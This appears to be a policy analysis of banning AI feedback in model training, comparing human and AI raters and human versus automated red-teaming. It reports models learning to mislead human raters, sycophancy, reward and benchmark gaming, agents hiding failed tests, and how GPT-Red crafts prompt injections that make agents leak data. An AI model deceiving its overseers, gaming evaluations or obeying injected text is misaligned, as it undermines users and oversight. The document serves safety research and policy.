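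An AI judge can avoid the problem by scoring each new answer directly. In Lee and colleagues' version, the judge reads an answer and gives a probability to each score from 1 to 10. The reward is the average weighted by those probabilities:

s = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + … + 10 × P(10)

If the judge gives scores of 7 and 8 a 50% probability each, the answer scores 7.5. The researchers rescale this score to between −1 and 1 before training. The judge can still be wrong about an unfamiliar answer, but it doesn't depend on ratings of the old model's answers, and it responds within seconds. A middle or broad ban would prohibit this method.

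### Experts, languages and turnaround

Developers can't buy more hours of expert work than experts are available to do. In the announcement *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Mercor's chief executive says that the company has more than five million experts in its network (Foody, 2026). But according to iFeng, Mercor says that only about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week.

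Mercor's revenue gives a rough idea of how much work that is. If its contractors receive two-thirds of $3 billion a year at an average of $86 an hour, they work about 23 million hours a year. Judging the million transcripts would occupy all of them for a month, and that counts the lawyers, doctors and journalists who could not judge a programming task. To finish in a week, the developer would need 50,000 qualified people working full time. The short comparisons would need 6,250 people for a week, which is more realistic because many more people could do them.

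Some judgments require rare knowledge. Judging medical advice takes medical training, as *Feeding the machine*, a feature on the data industry, points out. Experts also now find it difficult to improve on the best models, as Palazzolo describes in *OpenAI’s Models Are Getting Too Smart For Their Human Teachers*. Raising pay from $100 to $300 an hour could attract more specialists, but new ones would still take time to train. Even a specialist may not know whether an agent chose well. Ho argues that most work depends heavily on context, and that after watching a person complete a task successfully, it is still hard to tell whether a different approach would have worked.

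The current supply of human labelers partly reflects a weak job market. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce of laid-off professionals, underemployed writers, employees with side jobs and recent graduates with advanced degrees who can't find work. If hiring recovered, many would probably leave or ask for higher pay.

Safety teams would also have to compete with the rest of the company for the same people. Foody writes that labs want models that do "economically valuable work", and his company recruits experts to help them build such models. Under a middle or broad ban, developers would need human labels for that training too. A programmer who can tell whether an agent finished a task correctly can often also tell whether it deleted files it shouldn't have. If a developer only has enough programmers to check half of its transcripts, it has to choose between making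 the agent more capable and making it safer.

Raters must also be divided by language. A million comparisons spread evenly over 50 languages come to 20,000 per language, or 5,000 hours of rating, which is a week's work for 125 people. A supplier could probably find that many for Spanish or Vietnamese, but might struggle to find ten for a language with few speakers online. Recruiting is even harder when the task also requires expertise, as when someone asks about drug interactions in Amharic. Only 18% of the roles on AITraining.jobs in early December were open to applicants worldwide, so suppliers would have to recruit in many more countries.

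Suppliers can assemble people quickly for simple work. Katya received an offer on a Sunday evening to rate chatbot conversations, and the introductory video call began 45 minutes after she signed the contract. Developers get this flexibility by leaving workers with little job security. Katya's earlier project had stopped without warning two days after she joined. Speed can also reduce quality. In the Communications Workers of America survey, 87% of workers said they regularly received tasks they weren't adequately trained for.

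The delay matters most when a developer changes its model often. Suppose a safety team finds on Monday that a new version has started to hide failed tests from users. With an AI judge, the team could write an instruction, label 50,000 transcripts overnight and start retraining on Tuesday. With human experts who need two hours per transcript, the same job would take 100,000 hours, or 2,500 people working a 40-hour week. By the time the labels arrived, other teams might have changed the model several times. The developer could instead label a smaller sample, freeze the model while it waited, or release it with the problem only partly fixed. A sample would often be enough for a behavior this easy to recognize, so the delay would do more damage with problems that appear in many forms.

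### Raters who use chatbots

A developer could pay for human labels and receive AI labels anyway. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, asked 44 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to summarize medical abstracts. Using keystroke records and a program trained to recognize AI-written text, they estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model to do so.

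In a follow-up paper, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, Veselovsky and colleagues (2023) estimated that about 30% of workers used a language model on a summarizing task when the instructions didn't mention language models. Asking workers not to use one and making it harder, for instance by disabling copy and paste, cut the rate by about half. Ordinary quality checks may catch few of the workers who still use one. *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an AI survey-taker that passed 99.8% of standard attention checks, which are questions meant to catch careless or automated respondents.

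These studies did not measure how often vetted contractors use AI when comparing answers for a frontier developer. The rate could be lower, because such contractors often earn more and have a better job to lose. It could be higher, because chatbots have improved since 2023 and a choice between A and B contains no prose that a detector could check.

Having three raters label each pair would only partly solve the problem. If 30% of raters used a chatbot, independently of one another, at least two of the three labels would come from chatbots on about 22% of pairs. If 15% did, the figure would be 6%. Checking raters against each other could make the problem worse. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preferences are noisy but have little systematic bias, while AI preferences are consistent but biased. Raters who consult the same chatbot will therefore tend to agree, and a supplier that rewards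 agreement may keep them and dismiss honest raters who make ordinary mistakes.

Suppliers already monitor their workers. Katya had to pass a background check and install monitoring software on her computer before she could start. Such software can record a chatbot window on her screen, but not one on her phone. Suppliers also rely heavily on AI. An AI interviewer named Melvin screened Katya, and Foody writes that Mercor spends three times as much on running AI models as on its employees' salaries. A law requiring human labels would have to specify whether suppliers could use AI to choose raters, flag their mistakes or suggest corrections, since each could influence the final label.

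Having raters work in a supervised office without phones would give stronger assurance that the labels are human, but it would also raise costs and exclude many of the specialists and speakers of less common languages who now work for suppliers from home. On AITraining.jobs, 96% of open roles were remote.

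## Does human feedback produce safer models than AI feedback?

The published comparisons do not show that human feedback makes models safer in general. At Google and Anthropic, people judged the models trained with AI feedback less harmful. At OpenAI, the model trained with human feedback gave fewer unsafe answers but refused many more harmless requests. All of these experiments used small or old models, so they are better evidence of the mistakes each kind of rater teaches than of how a ban on AI feedback would affect a current frontier model.

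### The direct comparisons

Lee and colleagues trained two dialogue models to avoid harm, one on human preferences and one on AI preferences. Human raters judged 88% of the AI-trained model's responses harmless, compared with 76% for the human-trained model and 64% for a model that had received neither kind of feedback. Adjusting for response length gives 91%, 78% and 64%, so length doesn't explain the gap. In a separate test of helpfulness, raters preferred the AI-trained model 52% of the time, which is statistically a tie.

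The design gave AI feedback some advantages. The judge was PaLM 2 Large, a much stronger model than the PaLM 2 Extra-Small being trained. The researchers also chose the best of several prompts for the AI judge, but took the human preferences from a public dataset that Anthropic had collected for its own models. The test of harm did not measure usefulness, so a model that refused every request would have scored 100%.

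The reward model trained on AI labels predicted people's choices slightly less accurately than the one trained on human labels (69.7% against 72.1%), but people rated the model trained with it as more harmless. A reward model's accuracy at predicting individual human choices therefore seems to be a poor guide to how safe the final model will be, perhaps because some of those choices are mistakes.

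Anthropic had earlier introduced the method that Lee and colleagues simplified. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wanted to train a harmless assistant without any human labels for harm. They started with a model that had been trained only to be helpful, using human feedback, so it would assist with almost anything. When a user asked for help hacking into a neighbor's wifi, it recommended an app. The researchers told the model to identify what was harmful in its answer, and it wrote that the hack would invade the neighbor's privacy and might be illegal. They then told it to rewrite the answer, and it advised against the hack.

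Bai and colleagues put answers to each of 182,831 prompts through four rounds of criticism and rewriting, drawing one of 16 written principles at random for each round. They fine-tuned a new model on the rewritten answers and had it write two answers to every prompt. An AI judge compared the two using a principle, such as choosing what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". They used the judge's probabilities as labels, so a 55% to 45% split affected the reward model much less than a confident judgment would. They mixed these labels with 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, trained the reward model on the mixture and finished with ordinary reinforcement learning.

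A middle ban would rule out the AI judge's comparisons. It would also rule out most of the prompts, because an AI wrote 140,335 of them to provoke harmful answers. It is less clear whether the ban would cover the rewritten answers, since they are examples for the model to imitate, not labels, scores or attacks.

Crowdworkers held conversations in which two models replied at each turn, and they picked the better reply. Based on their choices, the 52-billion-parameter model trained with AI feedback was more harmless at a given level of helpfulness than a model trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. It was also almost never evasive, whereas the human-trained model often gave canned refusals.

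But the workers who supplied the training labels had followed different instructions from those who judged the test. Anthropic had asked the first group only to compare how harmful the answers were, and they rewarded evasive ones. It told the test judges that when two answers were equally harmless, they should prefer the one that explained the model's objection. The human-trained model was therefore marked down for evasiveness that its training had rewarded. On a separate scale of absolute harm, from 0 to 4, both models became less harmful as training went on.

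Lee and colleagues' human labels came from the same collection effort at Anthropic. The Google and Anthropic results are therefore not independent, because a flaw in those labels could explain both.

OpenAI's comparison in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) was a fairer test of human feedback. The annotators had spent several months labeling similar prompts under a detailed policy. For each prompt, an annotator collected four answers and rated each from 1 to 7. For a dangerous request, a perfect refusal scored 7, a long-winded refusal scored lower, and an answer containing forbidden material scored 1.

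For the AI version, the researchers broke the policy into yes-or-no statements, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticizes the user". A grader model estimated the probability that each statement was true of an answer, and training added a weighted sum of these probabilities to the usual reward:

R_total = R_helpful + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ

R_helpful is the score from a reward model trained on human judgments of helpfulness, each φ is the grader's probability that a statement about the answer is true, and each w is that statement's weight. Suppose an apology has a weight of 0.5 and criticism of the user has a weight of −1. A refusal that the grader thinks is 90% likely to contain an apology and 20% likely to criticize the user gains (0.5 × 0.9) − (1 × 0.2) = 0.25. The researchers needed only 518 human-labeled answers, which they used to refine the grader's instructions.

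Members of the research team, who did not know which model had written which answer, then judged the results.

| Training | Answers free of disallowed content | Safe requests answered | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| With human safety ratings | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| With AI-graded rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two percentages, so it weights unsafe answers and needless refusals equally. A developer that considered one percentage point of unsafe answers worse than about 4.5 points of needless refusals would choose the human-trained model. That preference would be reasonable for questions about pathogens but strange for a homework assistant. The human-trained model was also safer on 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. OpenAI's grader found disallowed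 content in 0.2% of its answers and 4.0% of the AI-trained model's, and two other automated graders ranked the models the same way.

The refusals came more from the dataset than from the annotators' judgment. The first human-trained model refused every safe request in OpenAI's test. Mu and colleagues found that only a third of the data on safe requests included a refusal with a low rating, so the reward model scored refusing almost as highly as helping. Safety data made up just 1% of the reward model's training set, but that was enough to spoil the model, and nobody noticed until training had finished. The researchers added more low-rated refusals and retrained the model to get the 84.7% in the table.

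The comparison changed the form of the feedback as well as its source. Annotators gave each answer one overall rating, while the AI grader answered about 20 narrow questions. A developer under a middle ban could ask people the same narrow questions and train a reward model on their replies. DeepMind had done something similar for its Sparrow chatbot, for which people checked more than 14,000 conversations against rules. Asking people narrow questions might recover much of the AI grader's advantage, though Mu and colleagues did not test this.

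### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

No frontier developer appears to have published a newer direct comparison of safety. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective*, an April 2026 review, still relies on Lee and colleagues for the claim that AI feedback can match human feedback. The behavior of released models can't show which kind of feedback produces safer models, because developers combine both kinds with other methods, such as OpenAI's adversarial training against GPT-Red.

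The older results probably understate the quality of today's AI judges. In OpenAI's experiment, the smallest grader labeled 44% of statements correctly and the largest, comparable in size to GPT-4, labeled 94% correctly. At Google, PaLM 2's agreement with people about summaries rose from 63% for the smallest version to 78% for the largest. But the answers have also become harder to judge. A grader that can spot a missing apology may not notice that a coding agent has quietly weakened a security check.

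AI feedback can go wrong when the model judging the answers is weak. Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse?*, repeated Constitutional AI on Llama 3-8B, a model less than a sixth the size of the one Anthropic used. The share of harmful prompts that drew a harmful answer fell from 71% to 42%, but the model's score on a helpfulness test also fell by 9.8%. The trained model also tended to end its answers by repeating the same polite phrases and smiley faces. Zhang traced this to repeated emojis in the model's own rewritten answers, which nobody had cleaned before training. A person reading a few dozen of those answers would probably have noticed the emojis.

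*How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?* (2025) found that Gemma-2 and Qwen-2.5 often failed to identify harm in their own answers. Llama-3.1 identified it more often, but sometimes added a warning and left the harmful content in place. Neither study included a model trained on human feedback, so they show the limits of self-criticism but not that people would have done better.

People outperformed AI in two other studies, though neither was mainly about safety. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) tested ways of filtering public preference data before training a reward model on it. Filtering by AI alone raised the average score on general benchmarks by 0.1 points, which could be chance, while filtering by people raised it by 2.3. *MM-RLHF* (2025) found that human experts compared answers about images and video much more accurately than GPT-4o, which missed fine visual details. GPT-4o is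 now an old model, and the Skywork researchers suspected that their AI judges were too weak, so current judges might narrow both gaps.

AI feedback may also be credited with gains that come from using a stronger model. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues studied a common recipe in which a model first imitates GPT-3.5's answers and then trains on GPT-4's preferences. Training on the preferences helped a great deal. But when the model imitated GPT-4's answers instead, imitation alone did as well as the full recipe or better, and adding GPT-4's preferences helped little. The experiments covered instruction-following, not safety, but they suggest that Google's small model might have gained much of its harmlessness by copying PaLM 2 Large directly. A middle ban that covered only labels, scores and attacks would still allow such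 copying.

### Errors that human raters teach

According to *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), RLHF depends on the assumptions that raters recognize good answers and that the reward model represents their preferences faithfully. People's tendency to like answers that agree with them undermines the first assumption, and a model trained on their choices learns to agree. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), a team led by Anthropic researchers analyzed human preference data and found that matching the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer a rater chose.

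Lambert's rule of thumb that human errors are mostly noise does not hold in this case. If most raters enjoy being told they are right, hiring more of them only strengthens the reward model's bias toward agreement.

In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, so sycophantic that it praised bad ideas and endorsed users' doubts and anger. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. The company later said that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

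The best warning also came from people. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said before release that the model's behavior felt slightly off, but the company went ahead because the automated tests looked good and users in a trial seemed to like the update. The testers were judging a product that millions of people would use, while the users were reacting to a single pleasant reply. A law requiring human feedback would treat both kinds of judgment alike, and could even push developers toward thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which cost nothing to collect.

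Raters also disagree, sometimes for good reasons. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) points out that preference data usually has no true label, because two careful people may want different things from an answer. One rater may want a model to answer a question about lock-picking in full, while another may want it to refuse. A reward model trained on both ratings learns a compromise that neither rater chose. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), a paper on testing mental health chatbots, cites a review that found no statistics on agreement between raters in most major RLHF papers.

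Disagreement among people also makes it hard to say how good an AI judge is. Lee and colleagues report that their best judge matched people's choices about summaries 78% of the time, slightly more often than people match each other (73% to 77%). But they tested the judge only on pairs where the human rater had been highly confident, which are presumably easier to judge.

Human raters make a more dangerous error when they approve wrong answers that sound right. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) gave people three to ten minutes to check a model's answers to questions about long passages and to programming problems. After RLHF, people judged the model's answers correct more often, but the answers were no more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programming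 problems. On the reading questions, the model had learned to invent or select evidence for its answer. On the programming problems, it wrote code that was harder to read and passed the simple tests that a hurried person would run.

The model learned to deceive without being instructed to, because training rewarded whatever raters approved, and making a wrong answer convincing was sometimes easier than finding the right one. The danger should grow as tasks get longer and harder, because raters who can't check an answer have to go by how trustworthy it seems. Giving them more time would help, but it would cost more. Programmatic checks would catch some wrong code, but not an agent that completed its task by copying a customer's private data.

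### Errors that AI judges teach

Lee and colleagues showed their AI judge each pair in both orders and averaged the results to correct for position bias, which was strongest in the smallest model. The largest version of PaLM 2 chose the same position both times in 18% of cases, nearly always the first, while the smallest did so in 56%, nearly always the second.

A judge's preference for its own writing is harder to remove. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that GPT-4 and Llama 2 rated their own summaries above others that people considered equally good. The better a model was at recognizing its own text, the more it favored that text. When a developer uses one version of a model to train the next, the judge may therefore reward familiar phrasing and reasoning, including familiar mistakes. A judge from another company could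 reduce the problem, though competitors may not allow this use of their models.

Judges can also be overconfident. When Bai and colleagues let their judge reason in writing before choosing, it was nearly always close to 100% certain. Models trained on those labels gave more extreme responses, so the researchers limited every probability to between 40% and 60%. They had to find this correction by trial and error, and a developer that skipped it would have trained on labels far more certain than the evidence supported.

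A model can also game an evaluation by earning high scores without giving good answers. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) wrote a program that answered every question with the same meaningless text, which no human rater would have mistaken for a good answer. They designed the text to confuse the GPT-4 judge about the format of its task, and the program achieved an 86.5% win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a popular test.

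Reinforcement learning can find such weaknesses without anyone designing an attack. When Anthropic trained its constitutional model for too long, the model started responding to most hostile prompts by lecturing users or reassuring them that "you are valid, valued, and cared for". Models can also exploit reward models trained on human ratings, but under RLHF, people regularly read new answers to label them. Bai and colleagues warn that developers who need less human feedback may release models that people have not observed thoroughly.

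Some errors may be invisible even to a careful reader. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues (2025) gave a model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. After they trained a copy of the original model on the lists, the copy named owls as its favorite animal far more often, though the lists contained nothing about animals. Misaligned behavior spread in the same way, even after the researchers filtered out numbers with sinister associations. The effect generally appeared only when both models had the same starting point, a condition that is common inside a company that builds each model from the last.

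These experiments used AI-written text, so they apply more directly to Constitutional AI's rewritten answers than to a judge's choice between two answers. Having a person choose between two AI-written answers would not remove the risk. Filtering is not a reliable safeguard either. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso and colleagues, October 2026) found that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

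### Why AI feedback works, and when it should fail

A model can become safer by training on its own judgments, even when it wrote the harmful answers it can recognize. Young (2026), in *Why Does RLAIF Work At All?*, suggests that this works because a model has learned more about human values than it uses when it writes. In its first stage of training, it is trained on a great deal of text about ethics, law and content moderation, but most of the text it learns to predict is unrelated to these subjects. A written principle prompts it to apply this unused knowledge when judging answers, and training on those judgments makes the knowledge affect the answers it writes.

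Young expresses this with vectors. Let h be the list of numbers by which a model internally represents an answer. The true safety of the answer is

S = h · v* + ε

where v* is the direction in the model's internal space that corresponds to safety, the dot product measures how far the answer lies in that direction, and ε is the part of safety that the model does not represent at all. A second vector, w, describes which answers the model tends to write, and a third, v_c, describes which answers it prefers when it judges them under a principle c. Training on those judgments changes the model's writing direction from w to

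w + λv_c

where λ is larger when the developer lets training move the model further. In the simplest case, the model becomes safer if v_c and v* point in broadly the same direction, and less safe if they point in opposite ones.

Young gives a two-dimensional example in which safety is the direction (1, 0). The untrained model writes in the direction (0.1, 0.995), so safety has little influence on its writing, but it judges in the direction (0.95, 0.31), which is close to safety. Adding the two and scaling the result to length 1 gives about (0.63, 0.78), which raises the safety component from 0.10 to 0.63. With a bad principle, whose direction is (−0.8, 0.6), the same calculation gives a safety component of −0.40, and the model favors harmful answers. The principle need not look malicious. Young suggests that "not being preachy" could have this effect if the texts from which the model learned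 what preachiness is also tended to mock caution.

The theory also sets a limit on what AI feedback can achieve. Let ρ measure how well the model represents safety, from 0 for not at all to 1 for perfectly, and let σ be the standard deviation of safety across answers. When the model chooses between two answers, even the best possible principle leaves it short of a perfect judge by an average of

(1 − ρ)σ / √π

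The shortfall is about 0.06σ if ρ is 0.9 and about 0.23σ if ρ is 0.6. The formula does not include the number of labels, so even ten times as many would not help a developer that had reached the limit. A judge with better internal representations would raise the limit, which fits the finding that larger judges agree with people more often.

AI feedback should therefore fail where the judge's training data contained too little of the relevant knowledge. Young's examples are new ethical dilemmas, the norms of particular cultures and values that have changed since the data was collected. If teenagers started using the name of a popular sweet for a dangerous new drug, a judge whose training data lacked the new meaning would mark an answer about where to buy it as harmless, and more labels from that judge would repeat the mistake. A human rater who knows the slang could correct it. The theory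 also does not hold for qualities such as assertiveness, where too little and too much are both bad, so no single direction leads to improvement.

Young concludes that the two methods complement each other, with AI feedback covering perhaps 95% of cases and people the rest. The 95% figure is illustrative, and Young reports no new experiments. Real values may not lie along a single direction, and people disagree about what they are. The theory also assumes that a judge reports its preferences sincerely, so it does not cover a capable model that recognizes the safer answer and deliberately picks the other one, the case that worries many safety researchers most.

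If Young is broadly right, a middle ban would force people to spend most of their time on cases an AI could have judged correctly, leaving less time for unfamiliar cases, where their knowledge is hardest to replace. But a developer that used only AI feedback would make the same errors on the unfamiliar cases however much it spent.

### People who judge with AI help

People can also do the judging with help from an AI. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024) describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to point out mistakes in code. According to OpenAI, people reviewing code with CriticGPT's help outperformed people without it 60% of the time. CriticGPT sometimes reported bugs that did not exist, but people working with it reported fewer of these than CriticGPT did alone.

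Combining human and AI feedback works best if the two make different mistakes. Suppose a person reading a long transcript misses 40% of an agent's unsafe actions, and an AI critic misses 10%. If their misses are independent and the person reads everything, the two together miss only 4%. But raters who are paid by the task have a strong incentive to stop looking whenever the critic finds nothing. If they do, the pair misses at least 10%, and the person can only help by dismissing false alarms.

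Pooling human and AI labels doesn't always help. When Lee and colleagues added AI preferences to their human ones in the summarization experiment, the model did no better than one trained on the human preferences alone. Mu and colleagues at OpenAI had more success using each source for a different purpose. On a smaller model, they added their AI-graded rules to the reward model trained on human safety ratings. Needless refusals fell by 16 percentage points compared with human feedback alone, while unsafe answers rose by about three. In the Skywork experiment, showing the AI judge similar examples that people had already checked raised the reward model's score by 0.9 points over AI filtering without them.

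A narrow ban would allow all these methods. A middle ban would prohibit the rules and the Skywork judge, because an AI produces the score or label. CriticGPT is harder to classify. A literal reading would permit it because a person still makes the choice, but if the AI describes one answer as dangerous and the other as fine, its description largely determines that choice. Regulators could require raters to record a judgment before they see the critic's comments and then allow them to revise it. This would preserve an independent human opinion and show how often the AI changed raters' minds, though it would take longer.

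If regulators banned AI comments altogether, raters would have to find every problem in a long transcript themselves. They would work under much the same conditions as the people in Wen and colleagues' experiment, except that the model trained to win their approval would be more capable.

A ban on AI feedback could also allow one method and forbid another that uses the same human judgments. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a project to teach AI agents when to keep information private, has two to six people comment on a pair of sample answers to each training prompt. It then tests two ways of scoring a new answer to that prompt. One uses an AI judge guided by those people's comments, and the other uses a reward model trained on all the comments in the training set. A law that exempted reward models trained on human ratings would still forbid the judge, even though only the judge is given the comments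 on that prompt when it scores the answer.

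## Can human red-teamers find what automated ones find?

People can find many of the weaknesses that automated attackers find, and some that those attackers never search for. But they would probably struggle to write the thousands of varied, successful attacks that a developer uses to remove a weakness through training. The best evidence on both points comes from GPT-Red, the automated attacker that OpenAI announced in July 2026 and used to train GPT-5.6 and, later, Astra.

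### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) describes a language model that OpenAI trained mainly to write prompt injections. These can be indirect, planted in material that an agent reads, or direct, typed by a user who wants to override the developer's instructions. GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time. It learned through self-play, a form of reinforcement learning in which an attacker and several defenders train at the same time.

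Suppose a defender model is sorting a user's email. The training system pauses it before it reads one message and lets GPT-Red edit that message. GPT-Red has a goal, such as making the defender leak simulated private data. It sees the user's latest request and the original message, and it can test drafts on the defender a limited number of times before submitting a final version. Programmatic checks and AI judges reject any attack that breaks the rules, for instance by changing something a real attacker couldn't reach, and GPT-Red earns nothing for it. If the attack is valid, the defender reads the edited message. GPT-Red earns a reward if the defender complies with the attack, and the defender earns one if it ignores the attack and finishes sorting the email. The training algorithm then updates both models before the next round.

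As the defenders learn to resist one kind of attack, GPT-Red has to find another to keep earning rewards. In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow set of attacks, so the researchers added more defenders with different strengths. When they trained only the attacker, it became better at beating the defender it trained against but worse against unfamiliar ones.

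The final run used roughly as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's recent production models. Wallace and colleagues call it the largest documented safety training run, though they give no figure for the computing power. OpenAI uses GPT-Red only internally to keep it away from criminals.

A middle ban would prohibit this loop, because the defenders learn from AI-written attacks. The developer could still test a finished model with an AI attacker, but the attacker would be weaker. The developer could ask an ordinary model to write attacks or, if the law allowed it, train an attacker against defenders that never change. A middle ban could therefore make testing worse even though it restricts only training.

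### The 84% and the 13%

OpenAI's human baseline comes from a public contest run by Gray Swan with $40,000 in prizes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. In each of the 41 scenarios, contestants could put text in one place where an AI agent would read it, and they tried to make the agent take a particular harmful action. In most scenarios, an attempt succeeded only if the agent's reply to its user also showed no sign of the attack.

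OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), which announces the model of the same name, reports that the model's attacks on GPT-5.1 succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for people. For this test, OpenAI rebuilt a contest that had used human-written attacks, removed those attacks and had GPT-Red write new ones. The scenarios and goals were different from those in GPT-Red's training.

Some of this gap may come from persistence. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, did about as well as people when it wrote a single attack per scenario without testing it. It did much better when it could test drafts on the target. If every attempt had an independent 13% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 13 would succeed is

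1 − 0.87¹³ ≈ 84%

Some scenarios are harder than others, so real attempts are not independent, and 13 of them would achieve less than this. GPT-Red also beat GPT-5.5 when both could test the same number of drafts, so its training clearly helped. But a person who gets one attempt is doing a different task from an attacker that gets many.

The contestants could also test drafts and read the agent's replies before deciding what to submit, but GPT-Red got more information from each test. It often saw how likely the defender had been to produce each word, and it received comments from AI judges. It could also write programs that tried many variations at once. *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer* (2026), by researchers at the University of Illinois and Capital One, tested feedback from the target agent, which diagnosed why an attack had failed before a separate model wrote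 the next one. Attacks succeeded 6% to 17% less often when the diagnosis could not draw on the target's reasoning.

A criminal would rarely have this information, so GPT-Red's success rate overstates the danger from outsiders. The extra information helps a developer looking for flaws before release. The developer could also share much of it with human testers, although the testers would take longer to read it.

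The 13% could also understate what people can do. Wallace and colleagues do not report how many human attempts it represents, and the contest's results depend heavily on whether one counts attempts or scenarios. Only 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, succeeded, but those successes covered 13 of 37 scenarios, or 35%. GPT-5.1 joined the contest late and drew fewer attempts than any other model. Dziemian and colleagues add that a small number of skilled contestants had an outsized influence on the results. A developer hiring testers would try to recruit those people, so the average contestant is a poor guide to what a professional team could do.

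Wallace and colleagues caution that GPT-Red is not universally better than people, who may find scenarios or whole classes of attack that it misses. It was also trained less on attacks over several turns of conversation, attacks in images and jailbreaks to obtain forbidden content. Each attacker in the contest had only one turn, so the 84% is weak evidence of how people and GPT-Red would compare in a long conversation.

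### A contest that people won

Nine months earlier, people had done better than an automated attacker. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) studied 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Designers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them, usually because they had tested the defenses on fixed lists of known attacks or with weak automated ones. Attackers who could adapt to the defense broke most of the 12 more than 90% of the time.

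The researchers also held a contest with $20,000 in prizes. More than 500 people took part, and together they beat every challenge. People and an automated attacker both attempted 29 of the scenarios. The automated attacker was an AI model that repeatedly rewrote its most promising attempts, using up to 800 queries per scenario. It succeeded 69% of the time, while people collectively succeeded in all 29.

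The result looks different for individuals, only three of whom attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75% of them, slightly more than the automated attacker, and the other two did worse than it. The automated attacker also had only one run at each scenario, while many people worked on each one independently. Nasr and colleagues think it would have done considerably better with more runs.

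| | Nasr and colleagues, October 2025 | Wallace and colleagues, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Automated attacker | General-purpose model, prompted to improve its attacks | Model trained by self-play to attack |
| Target | Several models, most with an added defense | GPT-5.1 |
| What counted as a human success | Any participant beating the scenario | Average success of human attacks; number of attempts not given |
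| Success rate for people | 100% | 13% |
| Success rate for the automated attacker | 69% | 84% |

The results are compatible. In 2025, a large crowd beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had not been trained for the task. In 2026, GPT-Red, which started from a newer model and was trained extensively for the task, beat the average human attack. The two studies share an author, Nasr. Neither compares a trained AI attacker with a large crowd under the same counting rule, so it is uncertain how a broad ban would affect the number of flaws found before release.

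The 2025 study also shows why developers need people to check automated attackers. One attacker learned to earn high scores by repeating a string many times, which revealed nothing useful about the defense. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked the successful attacks by hand. In the human contest, the automatic scoring sometimes made mistakes, and human judges decided the appeals.

### What people contribute

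*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company chooses what its outside testers examine. Staff start with hypotheses about who might cause harm, who might suffer it and how. For GPT-4, OpenAI prioritized the natural sciences, cybersecurity and signs that the model might seek power. For the image generator DALL-E 3, it was more concerned with misinformation and bias.

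Testers in an exploratory campaign can try whatever they like, while a structured campaign gives them particular threats to test. The interface also affects what they find. Direct access to the model lets them run tests with their own programs, while the finished product lets them test it more as ordinary users would. A page that shows several answers side by side makes inconsistencies easier to notice. Testers record each prompt and answer, rate the risk and explain the rating. A specialist in a country's politics might explain, for example, why a slogan that looks harmless to OpenAI's staff could provoke violence there.

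People can also report problems that nobody asked them to find. Testers of GPT-4o's speech feature found that the model sometimes replied in an imitation of the user's voice, and OpenAI used their data to build safeguards and a test for the problem. GPT-Red works toward an assigned goal and is not rewarded for noticing unrelated faults. A developer could train an AI model to search more broadly, but people would still have to decide which of its discoveries were faults. Imitating the user's voice, for example, raises the risk of fraud, but some users might want it as a feature.

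Outside testers are also more independent than an attacker the developer built. But Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that red-teaming campaigns take a lot of time and money, can distress the people involved and can leak dangerous techniques. Testers may also gain a commercial advantage from seeing a model early. Ahmad and colleagues expect better automation to let people concentrate on the most valuable work.

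An AI attacker has found attack strategies that a human red-teaming campaign missed. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025) described an attacker that the company had trained to test its browser agent. OpenAI said, as quoted by Fortune (2025), that this attacker used new strategies that had appeared in neither its human campaign nor outside reports. The attacker could also steer an agent through harmful tasks lasting tens or hundreds of steps, which would take a person a long time to explore. The comparison covers only one company's campaign, and a larger or differently recruited team might have found some of the same strategies.

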